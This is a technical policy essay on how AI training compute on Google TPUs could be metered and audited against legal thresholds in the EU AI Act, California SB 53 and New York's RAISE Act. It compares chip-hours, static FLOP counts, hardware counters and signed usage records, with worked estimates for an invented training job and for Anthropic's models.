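Google bases program goodput on required operations rather than executed ones, which makes sense for an efficiency score. If it used executed operations, engineers could raise the score by recomputing results that they had enough memory to keep. For the same reason, Google excludes training that is lost to a failure.

A compute meter has to include the wasted work because the chips performed it. Suppose the 1,000 chips in the first example are v6e chips and XLA makes each training step repeat its forward pass.

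| Operations included | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Required by the model, in saved steps | 1.43 × 10²³ |
| Required by the model, in all steps | 1.53 × 10²³ |
| Executed, in all steps | 2.04 × 10²³ |

The last total is 43% higher than the total used to calculate MPG. Checking the chips' activity against what their user declared requires the last total, because 6 × 10²² FLOPs of undeclared computation could otherwise be mistaken for waste. Runtime goodput also relies on the job to report which progress it saved. A user could copy a model's weights somewhere else and report the training steps as lost, which would remove them from the total.

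The required total can be more useful for comparing models. Two developers could train identical models on the same data, but one might execute a third more operations because its chips have less memory and it has to recompute some results. Whether a regulator should treat the two runs alike depends on how the law defines training compute. *ThunderSync* (2026), a system for training AI agents, records required operations and recomputation separately, so its users have both figures.

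Google already collects much of the data it would need to estimate required and executed operations across its own fleet. *CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automatically tuning XLA, explains that Google's compiler uploads each program's HLO graph both before and after optimization. A separate service requests a profile from running jobs every hour and covers about 90% of the fleet's accelerators. Google could estimate required operations from the first graph, executed operations from the second, and the number of runs from the profiles. The estimate would miss jobs whose owners had turned profiling off and any activity between the hourly profiles.

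## What the figures can support as a compute meter

Google can estimate the arithmetic its fleet performs because it controls the jobs, the compiler and the profiler. A compute meter has to work for someone with less control, such as a regulator who wants to know whether a model's training exceeded a legal limit. Training can take months, so the record has to cover restarts, idle periods and everything between profiles. The meter needs a unit that everyone defines the same way, and it has to count loops, branches and hand-written kernels correctly. The company being measured must not be able to alter the readings.

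Four figures that TPU tools and records already provide could serve as a starting point.

| Figure | Coverage over months | Unit | Unusual programs | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours × peak rate | Complete, from Google's allocation records | FLOPs the chips could have performed | Same limit for every program | Google |
| Static counts | One run of one program, with the number of runs from elsewhere | FLOPs, two per multiply-add | Loops need correction, and custom kernels may be missing | The user supplies the program, but an auditor can repeat the count |
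| Hardware counters | Only while someone is profiling | Matrix instructions, with no tested conversion to FLOPs | Should include kernels, loops and the branches that ran | The user, whose machine runs the profiler |
| Sampled utilization | Brief samples for as long as the collector runs | Percentage of a loosely defined maximum | Depends on which operations the metric includes | The user, whose machine runs the collector |

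Chip-hours are the only figure that is both complete and impossible for a customer to alter, but they measure how much arithmetic the chips could have done, which may be several times what they did. Converting chip-hours to a true upper bound on operations requires the chip's highest peak rate for any number format. On a v5e, a strict bound would also add about 3% for the vector unit, which can work at the same time as the matrix units.

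Even a loose bound is enough to show that most customers haven't performed 10²⁶ operations. At its 8-bit peak, a v6e would need 15.1 million chip-hours to perform that many, which would cost about $41 million at the list price of $2.70 per hour. A customer who has used a tenth of those hours can't have reached 10²⁶ operations on Google's v6e chips, and Google can establish this without inspecting the customer's programs.

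Google Cloud also publishes a runtime uptime metric, which measures the time since a job loaded libtpu, which reserves the chips for that job. This could help separate the job's hours from those of the whole rental. However, the metric comes from the runtime on the customer's machine, so it is easier to alter than Google's allocation records.

### What the law counts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should interpret this and other rules, and use 10²³ FLOPs as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply with the Act.

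In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains which computation to include in the total. Developers should include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. If they generate 100 samples and train on the best ten, they have to count the computation for all 100. They don't have to count evaluations, failed experiments, the training of separate reward models, or the recomputation of activations to save memory.

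The total is therefore closer to the operations a model requires than to those the chips execute. It also depends on the purpose of each computation, which a chip doesn't record. The same matrix multiplication would increase a hardware counter by the same amount in a safety evaluation as in a training step, so even with a perfect counter, calculating the total would require a reliable list of which jobs ran when and what they were for.

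The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. XLA's static counts follow the same rule, but XProf's normalized rate doesn't.

Developers can choose their own method as long as they document their assumptions and expect the result to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin covers some of the differences described in earlier sections. If a developer includes full recomputation by mistake, the reported figure is a third higher than the number of required operations, so the error is 25% of the reported figure. Getting the number of FLOPs per matrix instruction wrong by a factor of two would exceed the margin in either direction.

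*California SB 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. XLA's "flops" figure also includes integer operations, so its scope fits this wording fairly well. The definition doesn't specify an estimation method or error margin, or mention recomputation. A model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train without recomputation would take about 1.07 × 10²⁶ with full recomputation, so its legal status could depend on which total a court or regulator used.

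New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under these laws, the operation count mainly determines which developers have duties.

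Future laws may need to meter more than that. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think that a state could pass a law early in 2027 limiting the percentage of compute that AI companies use for research and development. The measured percentage would depend heavily on the unit. For example, a company might use 40% of its chips for research, running them at 45% of their peak rate, and the rest to serve customers, running them at 15%. Research would then take 40% of the chip-hours but 67% of the FLOPs.

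Such a law would also have to define research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a classification that should still work if companies relabel their activities. They would rather count some harmless work toward the limit than leave out work that speeds up AI progress. Chip-hours would be the easier unit for enforcing such a limit, since a company can assign a purpose to a job without anyone counting its operations.

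### Using TPU figures in the Commission's two methods

The Commission describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based method. The hardware-based formula is

C = N · L · H · U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the average utilization. For a rented TPU, Google's records give N and L, and its documentation gives H for each number format.

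U is the difficult term because the Commission doesn't define utilization. Using duty cycle would bring the result close to the upper bound, since duty cycle can be 100% while a chip waits for data. Using TensorCore utilization or counter-based utilization would bring the result closer to the number of operations the chip executed, including recomputation and padding.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) best fits the Commission's list of exclusions because it leaves out recomputation. But MFU is computed from a calculated FLOP count, so multiplying it by N · L · H only returns that count, including any error. A hardware-based estimate is an independent check only if U is measured.

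The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its examples. In one, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. If the true utilization was below 35%, that estimate is outside the 30% margin.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For large dense transformers, the Commission allows an approximation:

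C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. XLA's static count can replace the approximation. An auditor would take the count for one training step, correct it for loops and custom kernels, and multiply it by the number of steps. The count should come from the program before optimization, and the auditor would still have to subtract any recomputation that the programmer requested.

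The approximation leaves out the part of attention that depends on the length of the input. In a standard transformer with L layers of width W, P is about 12 · L · W². If each token attends only to earlier ones, the extra attention work on inputs of T tokens is about

T / (12 · W)

as a share of 6 · P · D. For a model 16,384 wide, this adds 4% at 8,192 tokens but 67% at 131,072. A developer who trained mainly on very long inputs and used the short formula would exceed the permitted error.

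The Commission's footnote on this point seems to contain a mistake. The Commission writes that the approximation is suitable when the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, but the
 comparison should use the model's width instead of its parameter count. Under the test as written, a model with 300 billion parameters would qualify even with an input of a billion tokens.

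### One job, three estimates

The following job is invented, but its numbers are plausible for a large training run. A developer trains a dense model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens in bf16, using 9,216 Ironwood chips for 60 days. TensorCore utilization averages 48%.

| Estimate | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 9,216 chips × 5.184 million seconds × 2,307 TFLOP/s | 1.10 × 10²⁶ |
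| From utilization | Upper bound × 48% | 5.29 × 10²⁵ |
| From the model | 6 × 300 billion × 20 trillion | 3.60 × 10²⁵ |

The largest estimate is 3.1 times the smallest. All three are above the European threshold of 10²⁵, so the choice of method doesn't change the result for that threshold. The upper bound alone can't show that the developer stayed below the 10²⁶ threshold, but the other two estimates are well below it.

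Attention and recomputation can explain most of the gap between the two lower estimates. If the model has 93 layers, each 16,384 wide, and trains on inputs of 8,192 tokens, attention raises the required total to 3.75 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Full recomputation adds a third, which brings the executed total to 5.00 × 10²⁵. Padding, work on the vector unit and sampling error could all contribute to the remaining 0.29 × 10²⁵, which is about 5% of the utilization-based estimate.

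A remainder of that size is harmless when the auditor is checking a threshold. It matters more if the auditor is looking for undeclared training, because 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs is more than four times the largest total among the Commission's examples of models with roughly a billion parameters. To rule out a small hidden run, the auditor would need to know much more about padding and about what TensorCore utilization measures than Google's documentation explains.

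The number format can also change the operation count. If all the matrix work had been in 8-bit format and the percentage measured how busy the matrix units were, the same 48% would represent 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold in California and New York. The model-based estimate would stay at 3.60 × 10²⁵. A gap that large would give an auditor good reason to check the format in the compiled program.

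### Outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute

People without access to a developer's records have to guess many of these inputs. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI models, estimates training compute from hardware use or from a count of operations. It prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware-based estimates typically require assumptions.

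Anthropic, which trains its Claude models partly on TPUs, has said that such outside estimates are usually too high for its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic made a similar correction earlier, saying that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, according to a note recorded by Willison (2025).

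Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised an estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong started by backslashN (2026). Nesov's response shows which assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
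| Number format | 8-bit | bf16 |
| Utilization | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Training FLOPs, using 6 · P · D | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The two totals differ by a factor of four and are on opposite sides of the 10²⁶ threshold. The number format and the utilization don't enter the 6 · P · D formula, but they matter when an estimator works backward from what the hardware could do or what the model costs to run. Chip records and a compiled program would have replaced most of these assumptions with facts. Kaplan's figure is the developer's own account, and a regulator would want a meter to check it.

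backslashN argued that the statement was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because dangerous models might need less of it than the agreements assume. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that recent improvements in training methods had made each operation worth about three times as much.

If a regulator responded by lowering a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to a third of that, chip-hours alone would be enough to rule out fewer customers, and the others would need a closer check. A customer using v6e chips would be certain to fall below the threshold only if it spent less than about $14 million, down from $41 million.

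### How far an auditor can rely on a static count

An auditor who has the program can repeat a static count without the chip, and the result is exact for dense matrix products. Even an error of a few percent would be well within the 30% margin. This is a strong argument for basing a threshold check on static counts.

The argument assumes that the count includes all the large matrix products. In the example job, a count that left out a hand-written attention kernel would miss about 4% of the required operations at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, but 40% at 131,072. If the feed-forward layers also used custom kernels, the count could miss most of the model's operations. An auditor should work out the missing operations from the kernel's code instead of relying on the operation count its author declared.

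A static count also doesn't show whether the program ran, so an auditor could accurately count the operations in the wrong program. Event traces record which operations ran and how often, and TPU-Z snapshots show the program on each core, so hardware counters aren't the only record of what ran. Counters add a record of arithmetic instructions that doesn't depend on XLA's estimate. They can't identify the program or its purpose, and converting their readings to FLOPs still requires the test described earlier.

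TPU-Z could help connect a static count to a run, because its fingerprints may identify the program and its run IDs may show how many steps have run. If the example job trained on 16 million tokens per step, it would take 1.25 million steps of about 4.1 seconds each, and each core's run ID should rise by about 870 every hour.

Google Cloud intended the fingerprint for debugging, and a fingerprint good enough for that may be too weak for an audit. An auditor would need to know that two different programs can't easily have the same fingerprint, and that compiling the same program twice produces the same fingerprint. Google's documentation doesn't establish either.

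A tester could answer part of the question by compiling one program on two machines with the same version of libtpu, then changing the size of a matrix, the value of a constant and the declared cost of a Pallas kernel, one at a time. The fingerprint should match across the two machines and change with the matrix size. If it also changes with the declared cost, it covers more than the instructions the chip executes, and an auditor would need the exact declarations to reproduce it.

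If a program's loops or branches depend on the data, even a reliable fingerprint wouldn't show how much work the program did in each run, so counters or event traces would have to measure it. This matters little for most training programs because every step does nearly the same work.

### Who has to trust whom

To check a customer's compute use, Google can calculate the upper bound from its own allocation records, without the customer's help. For a better estimate, Google would need utilization or counter readings that don't pass through the customer's machine, and it hasn't said whether it can collect these for TPUs.

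Google could also ask for the customer's program and make a static count. Many customers would object, because the HLO graph reveals the number and size of a model's layers. Google develops AI models too, so some of these customers are its competitors.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that outside parties such as cloud providers could verify how much compute a developer used without disclosing proprietary details, and lists this as an advantage of regulating by compute. The argument is convincing for chip-hours, because Google could give a regulator one number for each customer and chip type, which would reveal almost nothing about the customer's model.

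The claim is weaker for static counts, because whoever makes the count has to see the program. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality could make the count and give the regulator only the total. The auditor could also use Google's allocation records to check how long the job ran, so neither the developer nor Google would control all the evidence.

One cloud provider's records may still be incomplete. A developer might train a model on TPUs, generate its synthetic data on Nvidia chips elsewhere and start from a model that another company trained. European rules can require all of this compute to be counted toward the model's total, so the regulator would have to combine records from several providers without counting the same work twice.

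**A regulator checking Google** can't treat the company as a neutral source, because Google designs the TPUs, writes their closed-source compiler, defines the counters and runs the monitoring database. Agreement between XProf and Cloud Monitoring would be useful evidence of consistency, but both come from the company under investigation.

Outside information gives only a very loose upper bound on the number of operations performed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At 989 TFLOP/s per H100, these TPUs could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours. Some will go to other companies, but even a small share of them could perform far too many operations for the bound to rule out a large training run.

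A regulator would therefore need evidence from inside Google. For a run that Google declares, an auditor could recount the operations from the HLO graph and test the counters by running multiplications of known size. Ruling out undeclared runs is much harder, because the auditor has to account for the whole fleet. If the records left 5% of the capacity of those 800,000 chips unexplained, that 5% could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

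A separate study with the same title, written by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's research service, also covers this difference. Its abstract, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses the challenges of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. The study also calls for standardized ways to estimate training compute. A standard would remove many of the disagreements about recomputation, padding and number formats, but it wouldn't help an auditor find an undeclared run.

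Independent inspectors could close part of the gap by comparing job records with chip activity directly, so they would depend less on a tamper-proof meter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host independent evaluators who would have access to the company's internal systems and monitor metrics such as how it allocates compute. California may make outside checks compulsory, as recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) call for independent testing and verification through all stages of training.

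### Signed usage records

A signed record would make it harder to alter a reading between the chip and the person who relies on it. Each chip would hold a secret key that the host computer can't read. At regular intervals, the chip would use the key to sign a short record containing its identity, the time, its counter totals, the fingerprint of the current program and a sequence number. Anyone with the matching public key could detect a change to the record, and a gap in the sequence numbers would reveal a missing record.

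These records could be small because they would contain totals instead of a timeline. If every chip in the example job produced one 200-byte record per minute, the whole job would generate about 160 GB, far less than the 58 TB of XProf snapshots that a single host would generate in 30 days.

To work as a compute meter, the counters would have to run continuously, but XProf usually clears them at the start of each capture. A meter would need totals that users can't reset, or a signed record of every reset. It would also need a separate total for each number format.

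*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, describes a design for AI accelerators in general. A separate processor would monitor how an AI chip is used, inside an enclosure that protects the hardware against tampering. The design could in principle apply to TPUs, but someone would still have to decide which TPU events the processor should record and how many operations each one represents.

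Signatures would be most useful when Google, or a regulator working through Google, checks a customer, because the readings could then pass safely through the customer's machine. They would be less useful when a regulator checks Google, because Google would make both the chip and the key. The regulator would then need an independent party to examine the counter circuits and oversee key creation, as well as a complete list of the chips that should be sending records.
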